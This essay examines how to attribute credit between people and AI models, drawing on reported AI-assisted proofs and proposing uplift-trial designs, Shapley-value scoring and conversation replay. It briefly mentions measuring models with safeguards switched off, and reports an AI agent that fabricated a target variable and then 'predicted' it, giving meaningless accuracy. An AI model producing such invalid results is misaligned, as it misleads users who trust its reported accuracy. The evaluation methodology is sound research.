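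Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the running-time exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. The practical gain is tiny (about 1 percent for a list of a million numbers, ignoring other factors in the running time), but the result refutes both hypotheses. Both improvements follow from one new algorithm for multiplying a tall, thin table of numbers by a short, wide one when only some entries of the product matter. It adapts Coppersmith's matrix multiplication method to skip most of the work for the unwanted entries. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn a fast method for this kind of problem into faster algorithms for 3SUM and APSP.

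The original proof came from an internal Anthropic model, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams state on the first page that they did not come up with it. Vassilevska Williams has since listed their changes. They removed machinery the proof did not need, added missing citations and made the text readable for non-experts. They also made the model's randomized algorithm deterministic and extended the result to a potentially harder problem.

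The human contribution may have started earlier. Vassilevska Williams had been convinced since 2019 that some related conjectures were false, and had an approach for refuting them. A doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, tried it with several tensors (here, procedures that multiply small matrices and that a fast algorithm applies repeatedly), but none worked. Akmal's notes had been untouched since March 2023. According to Vassilevska Williams, the model used exactly this approach.

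### A three-day run

The third proof, of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, seems to have involved the least human guidance, but less information is available about it. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported in November 2026 that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, had found a proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote that month that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had worked through and understood it.

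The table shows who did each step. A question mark means that a limited search found no account of who did it.

| Step | Riemann hypothesis | 3SUM and shortest paths | Aaronson-Ambainis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge | ? | ? |
| Approach | Alpöge and Claude, after a result from OpenAI | Model; two researchers had tried it earlier | ? |
| Key lemma or step | Claude for the chain length; otherwise unclear | Model | ? |
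| Full argument | Mostly Claude | Model, then simplified and strengthened by two researchers | Research system |
| Check | Lean, run by many people | Two researchers reworked the proof | Lean and human experts |
| Exposition | Unfinished | Two researchers | ? |

The missing information shown by the question marks in the last column could change who deserves credit. If the model worked for three days without help, the proof would be its own. But if the company's staff had put a promising method into the system's instructions, they would deserve part of the credit, like an expert who writes the prompt for a model-alone arm.

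### What a check in Lean settles

A Lean proof can be wrong in only a few ways. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any proof of this kind, which Torres (2026) summarizes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
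3. Does it prove that statement and not some altered version?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean itself?

The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library answered all four within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code, that two independent tools confirmed it proves the library's existing statement of the hypothesis, and that several separately written checkers accepted the proof. The hypothesis is therefore proved, though nobody yet understands the whole argument.

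All of these checks would have come out the same whether Alpöge had typed every line of the code or Claude had worked alone. The communities' statement refers to "Alpöge's proof" and never mentions Claude, while Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, names both for the same files.

The share of lines that each party wrote is also almost meaningless as a measure of credit, because a proof can lose most of its lines and still establish the same theorem. Rubinstein reports that on November 25 Luke Sernau, with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, rewritten from the original 17 million.

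It is hard to credit the key idea at present because it is hard to identify. Alpöge's written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow. If mathematicians find a proof that avoids the long chain of theta lifts, the suggestion that so impressed Alpöge will turn out to have been unnecessary. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three companies' AI tools, but it still relies on 13 unproved assumptions in place of parts of the Lean code.

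Even a readable paper may describe a different argument from the one a computer verified. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid equations did not correspond to the written proof. Someone credited with an idea in a written proof like this might have contributed nothing to the verified argument.

Automatic checking also reduces the skill a person needs. Someone has to recognize a good laboratory plan among bad ones, but Lean can identify a valid proof for a user who understands none of the mathematics. Marcus (2026) points out in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that most other fields have no comparable check. A model's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a novice could use its output equally well in biology.

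### The legal tests, step by step

Choosing to work on the Riemann hypothesis earns no credit for a proof, because a general goal is not a conception. The same applies to whoever set a model to work on 3SUM, although refuting a hypothesis that most experts believe is a less obvious goal.

Alpöge chose the goal and also supplied part of the solution, by pointing Claude to a particular setting in which to combine two particular ideas. That would probably count as a significant contribution under the US patent office's 2024 guidance. But Alpöge did not yet have a complete idea, and the remaining work took far more than ordinary skill and went beyond what Alpöge knew. Claude's role was therefore larger than that of the NIH scientists who confirmed that AZT worked. If Claude were a person, Alpöge and Claude would probably be joint inventors. This judgment depends on Alpöge's account being accurate.

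Vassilevska Williams and Akmal had an approach but no tensor that made it work. Their approach resembles the strategy for finding the erythropoietin gene, which did not count as conception of the gene. Vassilevska Williams argues that the missing piece was small. The researchers could have refuted the hypotheses themselves with two simple prompts to Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1, both public models. The first prompt included Akmal's notes, a 1982 paper by Coppersmith, the paper that had posed the related conjectures, and an instruction to apply the approach using one of the two tensors in Coppersmith's paper.

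This is good evidence that the internal model was not essential once someone had the notes and the right tensor. But by the time of this experiment, Vassilevska Williams had seen the proof and knew where to look. Akmal had tried several tensors without finding one that worked, so directing the model to the right paper provided much of the answer. A fairer test would give the model the notes as they stood in 2023 and let it find the tensor itself.

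Vassilevska Williams also says that the model could find the proof only because of the field's earlier work and intuitions. That is probably true, but it does not make the field a joint inventor. Human mathematicians depend on earlier work too, and explaining the state of the art earns no credit under the third Pannu condition. Akmal's notes would be a different case if the model had seen them, but nothing suggests that it had.

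Each strengthened theorem is a separate claim. The model deserves the credit for the randomized algorithm. It also contributed to the deterministic algorithm, which still contains the model's main idea. Alman and Vassilevska Williams are contributors to that claim too if removing the randomness took more than a standard technique. Simplifying the proof and adding citations may be useful, but it creates no new claim. Inventorship is a poor measure of usefulness here, because a correct proof that only specialists can read gives most people very little capability.

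Formalizing a finished argument is the nearest thing in mathematics to reduction to practice. But a model that translates an argument into Lean may have to repair gaps in it, and a repair that takes a new idea is part of the conception. Finding such repairs would require comparing the argument before and after formalization.

### Three attempts that are not three arms

An uplift study would need attempts by a human alone, a model alone, and a human working with a model, and the Riemann hypothesis has attracted all three. Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, and within about eight hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had asked Claude for a proof. Claude did not find one, but it produced a different new result as a by-product. Alpöge, working with Claude, succeeded in proving the hypothesis.

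Each of the three apparent arms (human alone, model alone and assisted) has only one attempt. If all three attempts had the same chance of success and exactly one succeeded, it would be the assisted one a third of the time. The attempts also differed in who took part, how long they worked and what was already known. The model working alone may have been weaker than the one Alpöge used, and it did not have the October results to build on.

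History provides a better baseline for people without AI. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 150 years, so one of them was unlikely to do it in the same few weeks without AI. It is therefore reasonable to believe that Claude helped, but we can't estimate from this how much a typical mathematician would gain, or tell what Alpöge added to the model's work.

Marcus thinks that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone, because Alpöge guided it for months. The guidance shows that Alpöge contributed, but not that the contribution was necessary. The failed run slightly supports Marcus's view. On the other side, Torres summarizes a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Nobody appears to have directly tested whether the AI needed Alpöge's guidance, for instance by replaying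 the conversations without Alpöge's messages. Such a test would need a model trained before November 20, since the training data of later models may include the proof.

We also can't calculate a success rate from the 377 results without knowing how many problems OpenAI tried. A company that tries 1,000 problems, solves ten and publishes only those ten looks the same from outside as one that tries ten and solves them all. Even Anthropic's failed run on the Riemann hypothesis may be public only because it produced something else worth reporting.

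Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that this result is less open to the charge of selection because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. This addresses the suspicion that AI had solved famous problems that happened to be easy, but not selection among attempts, because other mathematicians may have worked on the same problem with the same models and failed.

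Repeated successes on one problem are more informative than a single success. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in late November Anthropic and OpenAI published Lean-verified proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other. Leslie Valiant proposed this conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, in 1979. Two successes with different companies' models make it less likely that the result depended on one exceptional mathematician. Attributing credit would still require knowing what each company's staff had told their model and whether either team had learned anything from the other's work.

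### Disclosing who did what

Some mathematicians and companies now describe the model's role when they publish. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a paper on a standard logic problem, appears on Hexagon, a site for mathematical papers. Its entry is labeled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts", and has a separate provenance section. The abstract credits the discovery to an internal research model.

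The label for human understanding is unusual, and it is useful because readers can see from it that there may be no one who can answer questions about parts of the proof. But readers can't tell from either label who had the idea. A person could come up with the whole argument and have a model write it up, or could understand every line of a proof they contributed nothing to.

Individual authors can be more specific. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, declares three uses of AI: typesetting, proofreading and "extensive discussions to help me understand the new algorithms". The last is the most important, and readers would not have learned of it from a simple statement that a person wrote the text. Harvey congratulates the model on its "brilliant ideas" and adds that the company's employees mostly do not understand the papers they released.

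The list of authors will probably not reveal the model's share. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that AI agents cannot be authors because they cannot be morally responsible for their work, and that the scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose what they contributed and take responsibility for the results. This is a sensible rule for deciding whom to hold accountable. But it keeps the model's name off the paper even if the model did everything, just as the rule that only people can be inventors keeps it off a patent, so all the information about credit has to come from the disclosure.

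For that purpose, a disclosure should cover the steps in the table above separately for each theorem, and cite dated prompts for the steps people and model shared. It should also give the number of attempts, including those on problems the model failed to solve. Companies have little reason to volunteer that number, but without it, even a perfect account of one proof cannot show how often the same method would work.

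## A study design that separates the idea from its execution

Researchers running an uplift trial can plan in advance how to determine who did what, whereas readers of a famous proof have to work it out afterward from logs and recollections. The researchers can ask participants to write down their ideas before seeing a model, give finished plans to people who had no part in writing them, and run the model alone as often as they like. They can use the tests from patent law to help decide which records to keep.

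### Four legal tests as four measurements

| Legal test | Measurement in a trial |
|---|---|
| A complete idea leaves only ordinary skill to supply | Plan-handover arm with fresh participants |
| Explaining the state of the art earns no credit | Internet-only baseline |
| Judges assign credit claim by claim | Separate score for each step |
| An inventor's own word is not enough | Time-stamped logs, and a plan written before anyone consults the model |

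In a plan-handover arm, one party writes a plan and another carries it out. The people who carry it out must be new to the project, because authors can fill a gap in their own plan from memory without noticing. Researchers define ordinary skill in advance and give each plan to several people at that level. If most of them succeed without adding anything to it, the plan was complete. Recruiting two groups, such as novices and trained technicians, also shows how much skill a plan requires. A plan that works for technicians but not for novices is still complete in the legal sense.

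The people who write the human plans should have internet search but no AI. A model's plan then gets credit only for being better than what people could put together from public sources.

Scoring each step separately prevents one party from getting all the credit. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue for several well-defined measures of success at key points of a protocol that divides into modules. A model might choose the materials, for example, while the person works out why the first attempt failed. Researchers should fix the list of steps before the trial, because anyone who writes it afterwards can inflate the model's share by splitting its contribution into ten steps and the person's into one.

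People are unreliable judges of their own contribution, so their accounts need corroboration. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, showed ten people an analysis of their own conversations with a model, and their estimates of who had contributed what moved by nearly two points on a five-point scale. A plan written before the first prompt is better evidence. Ideas already in the plan came from the person or the internet, and those that first appear in a model's reply probably came from the model. But writing a plan first may change how people use the model, so researchers should ask only a randomly chosen half of the participants to write one.

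Logs still need interpretation. Kim and colleagues had a language model label the actions in 638 real conversations as shaping the goal or carrying it out. People did 75 to 89 percent of the shaping, depending on the type of task, and models did 96 to 99 percent of the carrying out. "Shaping" is broader than conception, so these figures don't show that the ideas came mostly from people. Someone who asks for a one-day itinerary for Manhattan has shaped a goal without contributing any of the itinerary. The models' share of the shaping grew as the task moved toward more specific requirements, which are the closest thing in these data to conception.

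Counting messages can mislead too. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) classifies 302 messages that a researcher sent to an AI system. It counts 178 as steering, but 34 of those were status checks and only 29 proposed a research direction. *Pando* (2026) records 22 human inputs to a research agent over 25.5 hours and concludes that none directed the agent to any of its nine breakthroughs. The most consequential input was a nudge to try radical approaches, which ended a run of small adjustments without naming a specific approach. A patent court would probably give no credit for that nudge, although the agent might have stayed stuck without it.

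### Crossing the planner with the executor

The full design has four arms, or cells, in which a person or a model writes the plan and a person or a model carries it out. In this invented example, each cell has 100 attempts:

| | Person executes | Model executes |
|---|---|---|
| **Person plans** | 10% | 25% |
| **Model plans** | 40% | 45% |

In this example, the model's main contribution is the plan. Replacing a person's plan with the model's adds 30 points when a person executes it (10 to 40) and 20 points when the model does (25 to 45), an average of 25. Having the model execute the plan instead of a person adds 15 points when the plan is a person's (10 to 25) and 5 points when it is the model's (40 to 45), an average of 10.

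The interaction is the difference between the two planning effects, 20 − 30 = −10. If it is real, the model's plans help less when the model also carries them out, perhaps because a capable executor can repair a poor plan.

Each cell's success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p)/100. The four variances add up to 0.00765, and the square root of that is about 0.087, so the interaction has a standard error of about 8.7 points. The two average effects have half that, about 4.4 points, because each is the mean of two differences. The 95 percent confidence intervals are therefore:

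- **Moving the plan:** 16 to 34 points.
- **Moving the execution:** 1 to 19 points.
- **Interaction:** −27 to 7 points.

The planning effect is well established. The execution effect is significant at the usual 5 percent level (p is about 0.02), but it doesn't meet the stricter threshold of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims. The interaction could easily be zero. The same guidelines warn that testing an interaction takes about four times the sample of a main effect, because the standard error is twice as large. Researchers would need about 600 attempts per cell to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true interaction of 10 points at the 5 percent level.

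These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is not true if several people try the same plan. If five people try each plan and the correlation between their results is 0.3, the standard error of each cell's success rate rises by about half. Researchers therefore have to choose between testing many plans once, which gives a better estimate of how good the model's plans usually are, and testing a few plans many times, which shows whether a particular plan is complete.

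In all four cells, the plan needs to be handed to a person or model instance that did not write it. If people in the first cell carried out their own plans, they would have an advantage that people given a model's plan lacked. Likewise, the executing model should be a fresh copy that sees only the plan, not the planner's earlier reasoning. In laboratory work without robots, a model cannot carry out the plan, which rules out the right-hand column, but the left-hand column is enough to compare the plans.

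A fifth arm lets people and models collaborate however they like. If its success rate is clearly higher than that of the best of the four cells, collaborating freely works better than a fixed division of labor. If it is lower, people are probably losing some of the help the model could have given them, as the novices did on the biology tests. Part of any gain may come just from the chance to revise a plan after seeing results, which researchers can check by letting planners in the other cells make a set number of revisions.

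No published uplift trial seems to have used the whole design. The nearest experiment is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people supervised a language model on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. The experiment varied whether people could edit the model's plan and whether they could step in while the model carried it out. The success rate was 54 percent when people could do neither, 53 percent when they could only step in, 47 percent when they could only edit the plan, and 56 percent when they could do both. None of these overall differences was statistically significant.

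The averages hid opposite effects on different tasks. One plan combined two payments in a single step, and the model then missed one of them. Nobody completed that task without editing, but 10 to 13 percent did with it. On another task, the model's plan was already perfect, and people's edits lowered the success rate from 95 to 75 percent when the model executed the plan without help. An evaluator should therefore report the cells for each task as well as the overall average. The experiment doesn't show whose ideas were better, because people edited the model's plans rather than writing their own.

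### Dividing the score with Shapley values

A reader may want a single figure for each party's share. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is the average amount a party adds over every order in which the parties could join. With a person and a model, there are only two orders. Take the earlier invented case, in which people scored 20 alone (H), the model scored 50 alone (M) and the two scored 60 together (HM), and let the score with neither of them be 0:

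- **Model:** ½ × [(M − 0) + (HM − H)] = ½ × (50 + 40) = 45
- **Person:** ½ × [(H − 0) + (HM − M)] = ½ × (20 + 10) = 15

The method's main appeal is that its two values add up to the pair's score of 60, whereas the uplift (40) and the human's added value (10) add up to only 50.

The calculation depends on three assumptions. It gives both orders equal weight, although in practice the person usually comes first. It needs a score for the case with neither the person nor the model, and on a multiple-choice test guessing puts that score above zero. If guessing scores 10, the model's value falls to 40 and the person's to 10. The calculation also treats M as a property of the model. A weak prompt that lowered M to 30 would raise the person's value from 15 to 25, even though the person had done nothing different.

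Removing the model from the pair lowers the score by 40, and giving the model a task that nobody else is working on raises it by 50. The model's Shapley value, 45, is the average of these two effects. It is not itself a causal effect, because no single change to who takes part would change the score by 45.

Different situations can also have the same Shapley values. If the person and the model each score 0 alone and 60 together, each gets 30. If each scores 30 alone and they score 60 together, each gets 30 again. But restricting the model would remove the whole capability in the first case and only half of it in the second.

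*Diversity and its causes* recounts a related criticism by the biologist Richard Lewontin, who argued that any division of the differences between people into genetic and environmental parts depends on which genes and environments occur in the population studied. The shares of a trial's score credited to the person and the model similarly depend on who took part and which model they used.

*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on disclosing AI help in mathematics, points out that contributions can depend on each other. A person may reduce a problem to a simpler one, which lets a model prove a lemma that the rest of the person's proof needs. The paper favors describing each party's role over giving a percentage, which is also the better practice for uplift trials. Evaluators who do report Shapley values should also report H, M and HM, so that readers can see which situation the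 values describe.

### Replaying a conversation without the person

Logs show what a person wrote to a model, but not whether the model needed it. Researchers can test this by running the conversation again without the person's messages:

1. Keep the original task, model version, tools and settings.
2. Run the conversation many times with the person's messages in place.
3. Run it equally often with each message replaced by a neutral one such as "continue".
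4. Compare the two success rates.

The second step is necessary because models give different answers each time. Researchers will usually choose successful conversations, some of which succeeded partly by luck. If a conversation succeeds in only 60 of 100 reruns with every message in place, the right comparison is 60 percent rather than the original success. The neutral messages give the model as many turns as before, so that a drop in performance isn't simply due to the model having less time to work.

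Suppose the rate falls from 60 to 55 percent without the person's messages. The 5-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is not good evidence that the messages mattered. A fall to 10 percent would be strong evidence that they did.

Replay has a serious weakness. People write each message in response to what the model has just said, so when the model's replies change, a recorded message such as "use the second option" may no longer make sense. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a similar method with the same weakness, in which researchers blank out one of the model's replies and then replay the user's later messages as recorded. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) mostly avoids the problem by rewriting one message, holding the earlier conversation fixed, and measuring only the model's next reply. However, researchers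 can't tell from that reply whether the change would have affected the final result.

Identifying which message mattered is also hard. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) studies the related problem of finding the step where an AI agent went wrong. Suppose a run's outcome depended on step 5. Rerunning it from step 2 regenerates every later step, including step 5, so step 2 will seem important even if it was trivial. Shah therefore picks the latest step from which rerunning still changes the outcome. The method found the right step in artificial examples with known answers, which is a necessary check but much easier than a real conversation. Having a language model read the transcript and name the step is a poor substitute. On a 2025 benchmark that Shah cites, the best model named the correct step only about 14 percent of the time, though newer models may do better.

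Researchers could also randomize during the trial. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) proposes randomly assigning interventions at points in the middle of an agent's run, which makes replay unnecessary. In an uplift trial, researchers could get participants' consent to hold back a random selection of their suggestions. The model would then respond to what it actually received, and participants could adapt to its replies. This would reduce performance somewhat in the trial, and participants might find it frustrating.

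None of these methods works well when the conversation depends on physical experiments, because the model's responses in the rerun may call for a different experiment whose result isn't available.

### Whose capability is it?

Before seeing any results, an evaluator should write down a rule for turning the scores into a verdict. The first step is to choose a margin, the smallest difference in score that would matter to whoever will use the verdict. HM counts as close to another score only if the whole confidence interval for HM minus that score lies below the margin.

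1. If H, M and HM are all too low to be of practical use, nobody has the capability yet.
2. If H is close to HM or above it, and M is clearly lower, the capability is the human's.
3. If M is close to HM or above it, and H is clearly lower, the capability is the model's.
4. If both H and M are close to HM or above it, each party has the capability separately.
5. If HM exceeds both H and M by more than the margin, the capability is the pair's.
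6. In all other cases, the result is undetermined.

An evaluation that credits the pair should also state who supplied the idea, and the plan-handover arm provides the best evidence for that. If new participants given the model's plans succeed nearly as often as collaborators do, the model supplied the idea and people supplied only the execution. This distinction matters most for laboratory work, where M is zero because the model can't do physical tasks, and the rule would otherwise credit every success to the pair.

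The choice of margin can decide whether the capability is credited to the pair or to the model. With scores of 20, 50 and 60, and ignoring chance, it is credited to the pair under a margin of 5 points and to the model under a margin of 15. This is a good reason to choose the margin in advance and publish all three scores.

Many trials will be too small to give a clear result. Suppose half of 100 free collaborators succeed in the crossed trial, and take the 45 percent for model plans executed by a model as the model-alone score. The difference is 5 points, but its interval runs from about −9 to 19, so with a margin of 10 the result is undetermined. Researchers can run a model thousands of times, which removes most of the uncertainty about the model-alone score. But they would still need about 400 people in the assisted arm to bring the upper end of the interval down to 10, and a typical uplift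 trial is several times smaller than that.

Some cases fall between the categories.

People who build a model's prompts and tools deserve credit for that work, but a finished tool keeps working without them. In the virtual cell campaign, 42 of the 178 steering messages prescribed changes to the harness, the software that organizes the AI system's work. In the *Pando* project, people rewrote the agent's evaluation software and made it five times faster. If a published prompt or program raises M to the level of HM, an evaluator should treat the capability as the model's, because anyone can copy the setup. If an expert has to keep adjusting the setup for each new problem, the capability belongs to the model and that expert together.

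*NOVA* (2026), a mathematical treatment of discovery with AI, separates three expert roles, which are guiding the model's search, verifying its output and generating candidates. It measures the expert's total effect as the expected number of valid discoveries by the expert and AI together, divided by the expected number for the AI alone. When a person only selects or checks answers, the capability is the model's if a program could pick out the right answer instead, as Lean can with a formal proof, and the pair's if picking it out takes an expert.

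A person who gets around a model's safeguards adds access but not knowledge, so evaluators should measure M with the safeguards both on and off.

**Tasks with a short deadline.** The verdict may depend on how much time people have. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of a task's steps that a tool saves its user. A developer who takes 6 steps with AI and would have taken 10 without it has a score of (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4. Among 40 developers, the average was 0.45 for those with one hour and 0.31 for those with four hours. A capability might therefore belong to the human and model together under time pressure, but to the human alone without it. However, a language model estimates how many steps an average user would take without AI, and the score measures saved effort rather than success.

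The rule is about where a capability comes from, not who is to blame for using it. As *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues, a record of contributions is evidence for deciding who is accountable, but it does not settle the question.

### What practitioners warn about

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, who described ten problems with uplift studies. The researchers sorted these problems by three kinds of validity: construct (whether a study measures what it is meant to measure), internal (whether the model caused the difference) and external (whether the result holds for other people and settings). The last column suggests what each problem requires in a crossed trial.

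| Problem | Validity | In a crossed trial |
|---|---|---|
| The study answers a different question from the one decision-makers have | External | State which users and what period the result covers |
| Tasks cover only some routes to a goal | Construct | Do not treat one failed plan as ruling out others |
| A condition "without AI" is hard to define | Construct | List the software that human planners may use |
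| Real attackers and busy experts are hard to recruit | External | Describe the training of the people who stand in for them |
| Skill with AI varies and grows | Internal, external | Measure it before assigning anyone to an arm |
| Models change during a study | Construct, internal | Use one fixed version in every arm |
| Participants share AI access or cheat | Internal | Monitor human planners for AI use |
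| Participants know they have AI | Internal, external | Hide the source of each plan from its executor |
| Secrecy keeps methods out of reports | External | Let an independent reviewer see the details |
| Results go out of date and are hard to compare | External | Rerun the cells without people on each new model |

Changes to the model are especially risky when a trial has a model-alone arm, because researchers can finish that arm in an afternoon, while the human arms may take months. If the model changes in between, the difference HM − M partly measures the update. One practitioner found that models which had been able to run code later began to refuse more requests, though their names had not changed. If a developer will not guarantee a fixed version, researchers can at least spread the model-alone runs over the whole trial.

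Cheating would distort attribution as well as the size of the uplift. If participants assigned to plan without AI secretly consult a chatbot, some of the "human" plans are the model's, and the measured planning effect shrinks. The practitioners suggest restricted laptops, monitoring, and a period after the study in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay or facing other penalties.

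The crossed design makes it easier to control for participants' expectations than an ordinary uplift trial does. People know when they are chatting with a model, but researchers can give them a written plan without saying who wrote it. Si and colleagues hid the source of research ideas in this way.

The interviews also have limits. They took place in July and August 2025, and only 16 of the 53 people contacted took part. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, and most had worked on a single uplift study. The list is therefore useful for identifying what can go wrong, but not for estimating how often it does.

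### Reporting the trial

Several standards cover parts of such a trial. The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* include registering one main outcome in advance, logging activity with time stamps, giving both arms the same interface apart from the AI, and hiding from graders which arm an answer came from. They do not include running a model-alone arm. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

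For that arm, *STREAM (ChemBio)* is more useful, although its main checklist is for benchmarks. It calls for developers to report the exact model version, the active safeguards and the methods used to get the model's best performance. It also calls for them to state what result would have proved their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. For an attribution claim, that could be a minimum difference between HM and M.

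Medical researchers call a crossed trial a factorial trial and have rules for it. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* adapts a widely used medical checklist to these trials, after a survey of 104 panelists from 14 countries. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* says researchers should give their reason for using the design, state whether they expect an interaction and name the groups that form the main comparisons. In the worked example, these rules would stop a researcher from presenting the −10 as a discovery if nobody had predicted it.

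### Is the size of the gain enough?

One objection to attributing credit is that it takes a lot of work and seems irrelevant to safety decisions. Those decisions depend on how much more harm people could do with a model than without it (HM − H), and the harm is the same whoever had the idea.

The objection is right about one kind of decision. If a developer wants to know what a particular model does for a particular group of users today, a good two-arm trial is enough. Two models that produce the same uplift in that group create the same immediate risk from those users, so Shapley values should not change the decision.

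But a release decision also applies to people and years that the trial did not cover. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would do after a few more years of practice with the same model. The uplift in a trial measures current performance, and attribution helps predict how performance would change with more practice, other users or later models.

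Suppose two hypothetical capabilities both show an uplift of 40 points, from 20 to 60, but the model alone scores 58 on the first and 5 on the second. A two-arm trial would give the same forecast for both if people with no relevant skill got access, but their results could differ widely. On the first, they can copy the model's answers and score about 58, so their uplift is larger than in the trial. On the second, success depended on something the original participants supplied, and people who lack it may score close to 5.

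There is some direct evidence that different users get different results from the same AI model. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use the same AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left. Given the task in a single prompt, the agent would invent that record from certain variables and then "predict" it from those variables, so its high accuracy was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who produced a working model, 11 submitted one with this flaw.

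Experts more often divided up the work and questioned the agent's assumptions, while novices more often delegated. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid result. This is consistent with delegators' results coming mostly from the agent and experts' results coming partly from the experts themselves. The study had 20 participants and gave them half an hour for the main task, so it can only suggest this pattern.

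Attribution also helps predict what a better model will change. In Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), human-AI pairs outperformed the better of the two working alone when that was the person, but not when it was the AI. This suggests that human help can reduce performance once a model is better than its users, so uplift measured before that point is a poor guide to uplift afterwards.

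For laboratory tasks, researchers can estimate how much novices could gain from better plans by giving some of them a plan already known to work. If those novices succeed 40 percent of the time, a model that only writes better plans cannot raise their success rate much above that. Greater gains would have to come from help during the work, more practice or automated equipment. Evaluators can then watch for those developments as well as for new models.

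Attribution can also make testing cheaper. If earlier trials showed that assisted people score about as well as the model alone, evaluators can test each new model without people and use its score as a forecast, with an occasional human trial as a check. If people scored below the model, evaluators can treat the model's score as a warning of what people could reach by learning to copy it. If the capability depends on the person and model working together, each new model needs a new human trial.

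These forecasts can be wrong, because users learn and a new model may need a different kind of help. A second trial with the users or the model in question is better evidence than any inference from credit. Evaluators would have little need for attribution if they could run such a trial for every group and every model, but trials with people are slow and expensive, and new models can appear before one is finished, as happened during Active Site's bench trial.
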